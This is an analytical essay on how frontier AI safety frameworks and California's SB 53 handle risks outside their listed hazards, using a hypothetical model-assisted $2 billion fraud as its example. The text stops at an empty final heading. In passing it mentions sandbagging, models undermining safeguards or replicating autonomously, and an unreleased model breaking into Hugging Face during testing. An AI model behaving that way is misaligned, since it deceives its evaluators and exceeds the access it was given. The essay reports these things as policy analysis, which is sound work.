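# Catch-all clauses for unforeseen uses in AI risk frameworks

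## Why lists of AI hazards leave gaps

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks focus on a few named hazards, chiefly chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. A catch-all clause extends a rule beyond its list when a stated condition is met. Lawmakers in older fields such as export control have long used these clauses to cover dangers that nobody listed in advance, and some AI policies and laws now contain wording with a similar aim.

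Suppose a customer uses a model to run an investment fraud. The model drafts the prospectuses, invents the trading records and reassures nervous investors, while the customer reads the results each morning and decides what to do next. Investors lose $2 billion. Nobody built a weapon or broke into a computer, and the model followed the customer's instructions throughout.

The customer has plainly broken the criminal law, but it is less clear which rule required the developer to watch for this kind of fraud. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, and the fraud fits none of them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, comes closer. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic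 risk. The definition starts at $1 billion of lost property and includes theft by false pretense, but only where the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, and this customer oversaw it every morning. The developer's terms of use may well forbid the scheme, but breaching them does not trigger the testing and safeguards that a framework prescribes for a listed hazard.

The fraud is therefore an unlisted use, meaning a harmful use of a model that fits none of the categories in the rule meant to govern it. If a rule imposes nothing outside its categories, those categories form a closed list.

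### Why frameworks use lists

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have since published their own. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, made frameworks compulsory for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The California law may soon change. In November 2026 the Governor put forward recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards instead of the companies (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

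*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives the fullest account of why developers chose lists. Much of the reason is practical. Analysts can start from a bad outcome, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work backward through the steps an attacker would have to take. If a model might supply what the attacker lacks at one of those steps, they have a capability to test for. The developer can then set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. When a model crosses the threshold, the developer must judge whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough for release. This whole process depends on naming the outcome first. It is hard to see what a test for "any other serious harm" would measure, or which safeguard a developer would build in response to the score.

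In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had warned earlier that Astra might reach the threshold, and it ran more evaluations before deciding that it had. The finding meant that stronger safeguards were required. None of these steps would have happened under the framework if its list of hazards had not included cyberattack.

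Developers also use lists to ration effort. A nuclear plant has one job, whereas people can put a general-purpose model to almost any, so somebody has to decide which dangers deserve the most expensive precautions. The Frontier Model Forum gives four features that make a risk suitable for a framework:

- The model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as a search engine, already offer.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, which for economic damage means tens of billions of dollars.
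- There is a credible pathway to that harm, even if an unlikely one.
- The harm could arrive at once or be impossible to reverse, so that there is little time to react.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives similar criteria and a blunter reason for keeping the list short. The company expects to develop more robust safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by "spreading ourselves thin" over many. That seems right, though incomplete. A developer with a good defense against one route to mass death has probably done more for public safety than one that only describes many hazards briefly.

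Listing hazards in advance leaves out a procedure for finding them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading frameworks with the international risk-management standards used by makers of medical devices and other hazardous products. The standards describe how an organization should look for risks, rather than specifying a set of them. The organization examines the sources of risk, the possible events, the people affected, and the limits of what it knows. Frameworks mostly start with the risks already chosen, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that they tend to focus on a subset of risk domains. Some developers describe their process as "holistic", but Ziosi and colleagues found that they do not make clear what the word means in practice. The standards, however, are abstract and were not written with frontier AI in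 mind.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all revised their lists in second editions, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework again. Revising a list after a harmful use helps with the next one of the same kind, but comes too late for the one that prompted the revision.

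### Four kinds of gap

A hazard can be missing from a list for at least four different reasons, and these call for different fixes. People tend to overlook this when they speak of "unforeseen risks."

The purest case is a hazard that nobody had described when the list was written. Examples are naturally scarce. Loss of control is perhaps the nearest, since the Frontier Model Forum calls autonomous behavior risks "entirely novel" and notes that, unlike weapons and cyberattacks, they have no historical precedent. Developers still list these risks on the basis of argument, so a list can include hazards that haven't yet occurred, but not ones that nobody has thought of.

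A list can also miss a new route to a hazard it already names. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives the example of long context, a model's ability to take in a large amount of text at once. Analysts had pictured a model helping with a biological weapon by drawing on what it learned in training. With a long enough context, a user can supply the knowledge the model lacks, and the model can help by working from that. The hazard is still on the list, but the account of how the harm comes about is incomplete, and a test that measures only what the model knows unaided will miss the new route. The developer may still sincerely report that it has the hazard covered.

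Developers also leave out some known hazards on purpose. Anthropic says that it studies child safety, self-harm, political bias and effects on jobs outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that its threat intelligence work covers the use of models in cyberattacks. Cyberattacks therefore have no threshold of their own in Anthropic's policy, although they set off OpenAI's strongest safeguards. Either choice is defensible. Campos and colleagues would allow far fewer such omissions. They would let a developer exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the developer would have to document why. Anthropic selects risks by priority, so its policy can leave out a quite serious one.

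The last gap is a matter of size. A harm can be of exactly the listed kind and still fall below the severity bar, and the bars differ a good deal:

| Source of the bar | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident |
| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars |
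| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |

The $2 billion fraud is twice the threshold in California's SB 53 but far below the other two. (Anthropic addresses the Californian definition in separate compliance documents.) Thresholds like these also miss harm that accumulates across many small incidents. A thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would also cost $2 billion, but none would reach the SB 53 threshold on its own.

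Of the four, only the new hazard is fully unforeseen. With a new route, the drafters foresaw the harm but missed the path to it. Deliberate omissions and harms below the bar are foreseen almost by definition, because someone had to think about them to leave them out or set the bar.

Fraud is a foreseen hazard. The risk taxonomy in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a heading for misuse and criminal risks, and California's legislators evidently had fraud in mind when they wrote "theft by false pretense" into the statute. Anyone who wants frameworks to govern fraud can propose adding it to the list, with a threshold and a test, and argue for it openly. But nobody can propose adding a hazard that nobody has thought of, so a catch-all clause can cover hazards that a longer list cannot.

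A catch-all is also harder to apply to a hazard that the developer deliberately left off its list. A developer that considered fraud and left it out can reasonably argue that the document's general wording should not cover it. It cannot make a similar argument about a danger it never considered.

### Two meanings of "residual"

Some of the confusion about how much frameworks cover comes from the word "residual". In risk management, residual risk is the risk that remains after an organization picks a hazard and applies safeguards to it. The organization then decides whether it can accept that risk. Ziosi and colleagues find the term used this way in the standards and in some frameworks, including Meta's and Microsoft's. Anthropic expresses the same idea as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", which it analyzes for each threat model.

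In everyday English, "residual" means left over, so a reader could easily take a developer's promise to assess "residual risk" to cover every risk outside the main categories.

The two quantities are separate, and a little arithmetic shows how far apart they can be. Take the expected harm from a hazard to be its probability multiplied by its size. Let *L* be the set of listed hazards, *a*(*h*) the expected harm from hazard *h* once safeguards are in place, and *U* the expected harm from everything outside *L*. Then

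total risk = Σ *a*(*h*) over all *h* in *L* + *U*

Residual risk is the sum on the right-hand side without *U*. Suppose a developer has two listed hazards, each worth 10 units of expected harm, and its safeguards cut each to 1. Residual risk falls from 20 units to 2. If *U* is 30, total risk falls only from 50 to 32. The developer can truthfully report a residual risk of 2, but a reader who takes that for the total will underestimate it by a factor of 16. These numbers are invented, and any figure for *U* would have to be, because a framework built on a list doesn't assign anyone to estimate it.

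The separation is less complete in practice. Anthropic expects safeguards developed for its priority risks to be "often partially generalizable", and a monitoring team looking for weapons work may well discover a fraud. That would lower *U* by an amount the framework does not measure.

Readers can easily mistake low ratings for listed hazards for a low rating of overall risk. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from each of its four threat models as low or very low, and concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a societal cost-benefit test. The company says in the same document that these are not the only risks it considers important. Someone who reads only the summary table could still conclude that Anthropic had assessed the overall risk of its models and found it low. The ratings may be entirely sound for the listed hazards, but they are no evidence either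 way about unlisted ones, such as fraud.

### The parts of a clause

A rule about a listed hazard answers several practical questions without anyone having to ask them. In the Astra case the subject was cyberattack, the event that mattered was a finding that the model had reached the Critical level, OpenAI was the one looking, and stronger safeguards followed. A catch-all has to settle the same matters with no named hazard to help. Each clause in the comparison can be taken apart in the same way:

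- Its scope is the range of uses and harms it can reach.
- Its trigger is the fact that brings it into play, such as knowledge of a buyer's plans, an official notice or a recognized hazard.
- Someone must notice that fact, whether the developer, a seller, an employer or a government agency.
- Something follows, which may be anything from an internal discussion to a halt in sales or a fine.

A catch-all clause can be broad and still have no effect. If a framework covered "any other severe risk" and added nothing else, the fraud might be covered, depending on what counts as severe. But no event would trigger the clause, no one would be responsible for watching for such risks, and the developer could carry on as before without breaking its own policy.

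Three kinds of clause are meant to cover risks that a list leaves out. The first is the wording on unlisted risks in developers' policies and AI laws, which ranges from promises to watch for emerging dangers to legal definitions with open-ended terms. The second is the end-use catch-all in export controls, which requires a seller to get a license for goods that are on no control list if it knows, or the government has told it, that the buyer intends a forbidden use such as a weapons program. The third is the general duty, common in safety law, to keep people safe from hazards described only in general terms. Under such a duty, an employer can be at fault over a danger that no specific regulation mentions.

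## What developers' frameworks say about risks they do not list

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presents its list of hazards as complete. Each company has rewritten its framework since 2023, and the versions show what it has promised about dangers it hasn't named and how those promises have changed. The strongest promise is a standing duty to search for new hazards, and the weakest is a reminder that the company may act if it wants to. They are easy to confuse because they all admit that the list has gaps.

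### The search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI addressed unlisted risks most explicitly in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). That version tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI described the list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the search for unknown categories one of the framework's five elements.

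The Preparedness Framework also assigned the Preparedness team to watch for new kinds of catastrophic risk, partly by following research and monitoring how people misused the models. By default, the team reported every month to the company's leadership, the board and a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company. To propose a new risk category, the team had to write the text for it and give the evidence for and against. The advisory group assessed the case, its chair forwarded it to the leadership with suggested next steps, and the leadership decided. The board could reverse the decision. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask for a faster process.

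This process had most of what a catch-all clause needs. It covered any catastrophic risk, made a particular team responsible for noticing the danger, and required a written case. Its weakness was that OpenAI could release the model while the case was still moving up through the company. OpenAI's firm limits barred it from deploying a model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards, and from continuing to develop one that scored above "high". But only the four tracked categories were scored, so the limits did not apply to other dangers. Even on the fast track, the leadership had to coordinate a reaction but could choose what it would be.

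OpenAI's 2023 framework roughly covered the $2 billion investment fraud under persuasion. The "medium" level was for models that gave significant help to ordinary scams, and "high" began with a model as persuasive as someone who could change a whole country's politics. Helping a fraudster would therefore have put a model at "medium", a rating that did not prevent OpenAI from deploying it.

OpenAI's preparedness team was to search for unknown unknowns. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that it still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). By then, the search had been out of OpenAI's framework for more than a year.

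### Five tests for joining the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dates from April of that year and has a different structure. The company decides where to focus, measures capabilities, applies safeguards and builds trust with outsiders. A "holistic risk assessment" takes the place of the separate search. It draws on OpenAI's own research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry bodies and the US government. If the assessment turns up a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI "may decide" to monitor the capability behind it. To become a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards, the capability must create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

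- **Plausible.** It is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with so little expertise using the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI.
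- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria. Four of them closely resemble the Frontier Model Forum's features of a suitable risk, and the other, "measurable", is not on the Forum's list.

Three of OpenAI's criteria (severity, novelty and speed) describe the harm itself, so a hazard nobody has thought of can already meet them. The other two depend on what OpenAI knows. A hazard fails "plausible" if nobody has worked out how it would come about and "measurable" if nobody has designed a test for it, so an unforeseen hazard fails both by definition, however dangerous it is.

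A harm without precedent can meet OpenAI's pathway requirement if there is a credible account of how it could happen. OpenAI lists AI self-improvement on that basis.

The measurability criterion is harder to meet, and it can exclude well-known hazards. Nuclear weapons belonged to a tracked category in the beta. In 2025 OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked list, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. If a danger understood since 1945 can be removed partly because the company cannot test for it, a new and unfamiliar one is unlikely to be tracked.

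Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the second version applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. This fairly describes the tracked list. The beta's provision for unknown risks was attractive because it let staff work on such risks before they had identified any. But the beta applied its limits to a new risk only after the leadership had added it to the list, so the 2025 revision removed a duty to search for unknown risks rather than a limit on unlisted ones.

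Fraud fails the criteria for different reasons. A $2 billion fraud is far below the threshold of hundreds of billions, and people ran frauds of that size long before 2021. The pathway to harm is obvious, though, and testing how well a model deceives investors seems feasible. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list at the same time because, in its view, persuasion risks did not fit the criteria.

The 2025 text sets no date for reconsidering the list of Tracked Categories, which OpenAI reviews "periodically" or when it learns something significant. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, and the company commits to investigating them. But the framework does not require OpenAI to find hazards missing from the list, so an employee who thinks it has missed one would struggle to point to a violation.

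### Research Categories as a waiting list

Capabilities that fall short of the criteria can become Research Categories. OpenAI named five:

- long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently under testing than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

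For each of these, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, work on ways to measure the capability, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether the evidence justifies a change in practice.

Some topics on this list have consequences beyond further study. If a model has reached a High or Critical threshold in a Tracked Category and is also capable of long-range autonomy, OpenAI must also report on safeguards against misalignment. If a model sandbags, OpenAI should find a way around it or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. These consequences mostly follow from a problem with a listed hazard, though. OpenAI describes responding to autonomous replication by promoting it to the tracked list, and to nuclear capabilities by heightening safeguards in consultation with the government.

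The waiting list therefore helps with hazards that someone has identified but cannot yet measure. It does not cover hazards that nobody has identified, and it has no deadline for promoting or removing the ones it lists.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it announced the latest rewrite in August 2026, models were already approaching or reaching that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the time, as Constantin reported. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still used the April 2025 version for Astra's Critical rating, and it does not appear to have published a replacement since. OpenAI did not break a promise, because "we expect" is a forecast. Much of what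 developers write about unlisted risks is also worded as a forecast, and it is easy to read as a commitment.

### A wider definition with four categories

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. OpenAI said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for its own approach.

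The governance framework uses a much broader idea of severe harm. It covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from OpenAI's most advanced models, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident on roughly the scale set by SB 53. The $1 billion financial figure is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. Because OpenAI uses the word "including", other kinds of harm could also qualify.

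OpenAI then narrows this definition, saying that it "currently addresses" four categories: cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The first sentence would work reasonably well as a catch-all on its own, but combined with the second it gives the reasons for a list, and that list determines what OpenAI tests.

The fraud described earlier cost more than $1 billion and the model contributed materially, so it probably meets the definition, although months of deception may not count as a single incident. It involved no cyberattack or weapon. Loss of control includes theft only when a model acts autonomously, and here the customer was supervising it. The remaining category is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as the strategic distortion of human behavior. That could be stretched to cover lying to investors,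 though OpenAI's examples are influence operations and election interference.

Even then, little would change before release. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, but calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it. It thinks monitoring after release may work better.

The word "foreseeable" limits the definition in a different way. Lawyers usually take it to mean what a reasonable person could have anticipated, which is broader than what the company did anticipate. On that reading, the definition covers a hazard that OpenAI carelessly overlooked, but not one that nobody could have foreseen. The word "currently" allows OpenAI to add a category later, but no particular event requires it to.

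The incident response plan depends less on categories than any other part of the document. OpenAI can learn of a possible AI safety incident through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then assess whether it qualifies and how severe it is. Response teams contain it if necessary, look for the root cause and consider whether the law requires a report. OpenAI describes the plan as broad in scope, and it could plausibly cover a large fraud or a hazard that nobody had imagined. The plan starts only when something has gone wrong or seems about to, so it cannot replace testing before release. For an unforeseen hazard, though, an early warning from users may be the best anyone can hope for.

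### Anthropic's list as a minimum

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out threat models, the specific ways Anthropic's AI might cause a catastrophe. These must include the threat models listed in the policy "at a minimum", so Anthropic can add others in any report without amending the policy. Anthropic must also publish its criteria for choosing threat models and provide an overall assessment of risk.

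Anthropic's duty to publish the criteria it used to choose hazards is useful because anyone can then ask why a particular hazard does not meet them. A developer with a closed list can leave a hazard out without explanation. The duty is modest, though, since it does not require Anthropic to answer the question or to add a hazard that meets the criteria.

The scope of the overall assessment is less clear. Anthropic promises the assessment in one short sentence and does not say what "overall" includes. It could mean only the combined risk from all the threat models, or also the expected harm from everything else (*U* in the earlier formula). The next item in the policy suggests the narrower meaning, because it commits Anthropic to explaining whether benefits justify the "identified risks". A report could satisfy the policy on either reading.

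Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how a company might address whether its list of risks is complete. The report's argument about misaligned AI includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a numbered claim. The company therefore has to defend the completeness of its list, and critics can challenge it directly. The claim covers only misalignment, but the same approach would suit the full set of threat models.

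The definition of catastrophic risk is also open-ended. Anthropic uses the term "in its plain meaning", so a hazard that nobody has named can count as catastrophic if it is severe enough. OpenAI's governance framework, by contrast, can cover much less severe harms, but they must be foreseeable. The fraud is still not nearly severe enough to count under Anthropic's wording.

Anthropic's executives are mostly the ones who apply that plain meaning. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, makes judgment calls on how to interpret it. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on a Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers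 already create.

Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request a review. Much of the reviewers' brief concerns "the identified risks", but they also report any disagreement with the key claims, so they could argue that the list of risks is too short.

#### Listed hazards that stand in for others

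Some entries on both companies' lists partly cover hazards that the lists omit. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that can automate research, partly because faster AI progress could make all the other listed threats "(and more)" develop very quickly. OpenAI similarly worries that self-improving AI could create new risks faster than the company could identify them. Both developers can therefore test for a general ability without naming every danger that might come from it. Such a test could miss the fraud, because a model can write a convincing prospectus long before it can automate research.

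Anthropic attaches a broad commitment to this threshold. If it has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. The commitment names no specific hazard, and it has a scope, a trigger and a serious consequence, which makes it the closest thing to a true catch-all in either company's policy.

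However, this commitment applies only while Anthropic believes that it has a significant lead, and a company with several close rivals may never have one. Under a second commitment, Anthropic would match or exceed its competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary, if every competitor that has such a model or is about to have one can make a strong safety argument. Neither commitment applies in a close race among less careful companies.

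#### From fixed commitments to reports

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had a more rigid list of risks and attached firmer consequences to it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, partly because fixed tests "may miss emerging risks." In March 2025 it promised to reconsider all of its thresholds whenever it upgraded its required safeguards. This gave Anthropic a regular opportunity to look for gaps, but the timing depended on its models' progress in the hazards already listed.

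In its February 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace of development. The new policy allows for a wider discussion of risk than the old one, but fewer of its provisions would force the company to stop.

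In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even when its policy does not require a pause, and said that this was already the case (Anthropic, 2026). Because Anthropic can use this power without pointing to a risk category, threshold or evidence, the power can cover any risk, but it also gives outsiders no commitment to rely on.

A company may still use such a power. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That reason applies equally to listed and unlisted hazards. The pause is some evidence that companies can exercise restraint when no rule compels them,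 though one pause cannot show how Anthropic would treat an obscure warning about a single unfamiliar use.

### Usage policies as a second net

OpenAI and Anthropic address many of the harms their frameworks leave out through their usage policies, the terms that customers accept to use a model. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, it said it would deal with those risks through its terms of service, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring for violations (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic likewise says that its Usage Policy covers concerns other than catastrophic risk.

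These policies can cover much smaller harms, and they don't need a threat model. A ban on using a model for fraud applies to a $2 million scheme as well as a $2 billion one, and to methods of deception that nobody has thought of yet. The developer can change the terms without designing a new test. These policies are probably the more useful safeguard against known kinds of wrongdoing carried out in new ways.

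The terms, however, restrict only the customer's conduct, not the developer's. If investigators discover the fraud, the developer can close the account, and the customer may move to another model. The discovery does not trigger any of the framework's testing or safeguards, and the developer decides how much effort to put into looking for fraud. A customer who breaches the terms breaks a contract with the developer, and the defrauded investors are not parties to that contract.

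A usage policy also applies only to users. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was no customer account to close. A new danger may arise without anyone breaking the policy if it comes from the model's own behavior, or from many people each using the model within the rules.

Frameworks and usage policies rely on some of the same safeguards. For the less advanced of its chemical and biological thresholds, Anthropic suggests that a developer will probably need restrictions on what the model does, ways to detect Usage Policy violations quickly, or both. But a framework gives the company a reason to act before release, while a usage policy usually applies only after someone has started to misuse the model.

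### How much should be left to discretion?

Developers keep most decisions about unlisted risks for themselves, and they have a good argument for keeping some of them. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents does not stop investment fraud, and nobody can commit today to the right filter for a danger no one has described. Anthropic came to think that a specific list of future controls was "overly rigid" even for known hazards, and it now prefers to ask what safety argument a developer should be able to make.

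If any suspicion of an unlisted hazard automatically halted a release, a company would either halt releases constantly or teach its staff not to report their suspicions.

These arguments are persuasive about why developers don't choose safeguards for unlisted risks in advance, but much less persuasive as a reason to omit procedures for finding and handling those risks. OpenAI gave a team the job of looking for unknown hazards, asked for a monthly report and let the board overrule the leadership, all without needing to know what the next hazard would be. The difficulty of choosing safeguards in advance therefore does not explain why OpenAI removed the duty to search. A developer could go a little further, also without foresight, and promise that once staff report a serious unlisted danger, it will not widen access to the model until a named executive has written down a decision and the reasons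 for it.

Anthropic defended its 2026 rewrite by arguing that a developer that stops alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. An executive with discretion to decide whether a new, unlisted danger is serious faces the same pressure. Outsiders can at least compare a decision about a listed hazard with a published threshold, but when there is no threshold, they cannot tell whether the company investigated the danger and reasonably dismissed it or never looked.

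Listed hazards have this problem too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, argues that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment." A monthly search that finds nothing may also turn into routine paperwork, and OpenAI's version was in force for only sixteen months, so there is little to judge it by. Even so, a duty to search and record the result is a small burden for a large developer, and it leaves the company free to decide how to respond to what it finds.

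The table sorts the companies' wording by what it requires of them. The first row is no longer in force.

| Wording | Who decides | Must anything follow? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: continual search for unknown categories of risk | Leadership, on advice; the board can reverse | Yes: regular reports, and a written case for any new category. No hold on the model |
| OpenAI, 2025: review of Tracked Categories against five criteria | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | A review from time to time. Adding a category is optional |
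| OpenAI, 2025: Research Categories | The same | Yes: research and periodic review. Stronger safeguards in some cases |
| OpenAI, 2026: broad definition of severe harm | OpenAI | Risk assessment for the four current categories. No set response for others |
| OpenAI, 2026: incident response plan | OpenAI's incident staff | Yes: an assessment, then an investigation if the event qualifies |
| Anthropic, 2026: listed threat models "at a minimum" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes: published criteria and an overall assessment. No duty to add a hazard |
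| Anthropic, 2026: catastrophic risk contained while in the lead | Anthropic | Yes: delay until there is a strong argument for safety, or until the lead is gone |
| Anthropic, 2026: freedom to pause in any circumstances | Anthropic | No |
| Usage policies | The developer, as a party to the contract | No change to testing or release. The developer may act against the customer |

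## How an unlisted risk is found and added to the list

A catch-all clause has no effect until someone finds a risk that isn't listed. Developers and others can find one by testing a model before release, watching how people use it, listening to outsiders, or investigating incidents. Someone then has to add it to the framework's list, which the people who found it usually can't do themselves.

### Searching before release

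Most tests before release look for risks already on the list. A team that worries about biological weapons writes questions about biological weapons, which won't uncover a risk of fraud. Red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, can be more open-ended. Testers get access to the model, some time, and a broad instruction to find out what harm it could do. If they find something unexpected, analysts work out how it could lead to serious harm and how likely that is. The result may be a new category, or a new route to a hazard already on the list.

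If this method finds no harmful behavior, that is only weak evidence that there is none. Suppose testers run *n* independent sessions and see no harm. The true rate *p* could still be about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance that all *n* sessions are clean, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is about 5%. So 3,000 clean sessions are compatible with one harmful session in every 1,000, which would mean 1,000 a day for a model that handles a million sessions a day. The calculation also assumes that testers behave like users and recognize harm when they see it. They may miss some harms, such as a well-written prospectus for an invented fund, which looks much like one for a real fund.

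In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues checked whether developers commit to any search of this kind. The researchers, most of them at the risk-management group SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed all 780 for consistency.

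"Identification of unknown risks" makes up 20% of the risk identification group, or 5% of the total. To score well, a framework must commit the company to a pre-release process dedicated to finding unknown risks, including new routes to listed harms. It must also state the testers' time, resources, access and expertise, and explain why these are adequate. An internal process earns up to 70% of the marks, and an external one the other 30%. A separate criterion under risk treatment covers the search for new risks after release, but carries much less weight.

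| Company | Finding unknown risks before release | Monitoring for new risks after release | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 5% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 11% |
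| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 8% |
| Median | 0% | 7.5% | 18% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on searching for unlisted risks before release. Amazon had the highest score, 10%, which is the score for a bare mention. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA indicated that it might test for "emerging risks". Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI promised such a search in its 2023 framework.

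The researchers scored only the frameworks, so a company that does open-ended testing without promising it gets no credit. Anthropic, for instance, published research on such testing in 2022. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall, and some of the researchers had helped to write the benchmark behind the criteria. These are fair reasons to distrust small differences between companies, but they don't account for the nine scores of zero, which anyone can check by looking for the missing process in the frameworks.

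The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covered the same point in the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. It described each company's approach to unknown risks without scoring it:

- **Anthropic** specified no measures before release for finding new risk domains, though its red teaming and its rewards for reporting flaws could help.
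- **OpenAI** mentioned similar practices.
- **Google DeepMind** promised to "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains" where severe risks might arise.
- **Meta** held workshops where experts looked for new catastrophic outcomes, and designed new assessments if they found any.
- **xAI** had no process specifically for unknown risks.
- **DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud** had published no framework.

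Google DeepMind and Meta look better in the institute's description than in the scoring study, mostly because the description includes any relevant promise, while the study requires a dedicated process before release. The stricter test seems right for unlisted risks, because a promise to keep assessing does not assign anyone to do it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) kept risk identification as one of four indicators of framework quality. Its seven reviewers graded the four together, so there is no separate grade for how companies handle unknown risks. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, and the other seven companies a C or lower. The institute praised Meta for adding detail on how it identifies risks.

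### Finding risks after release

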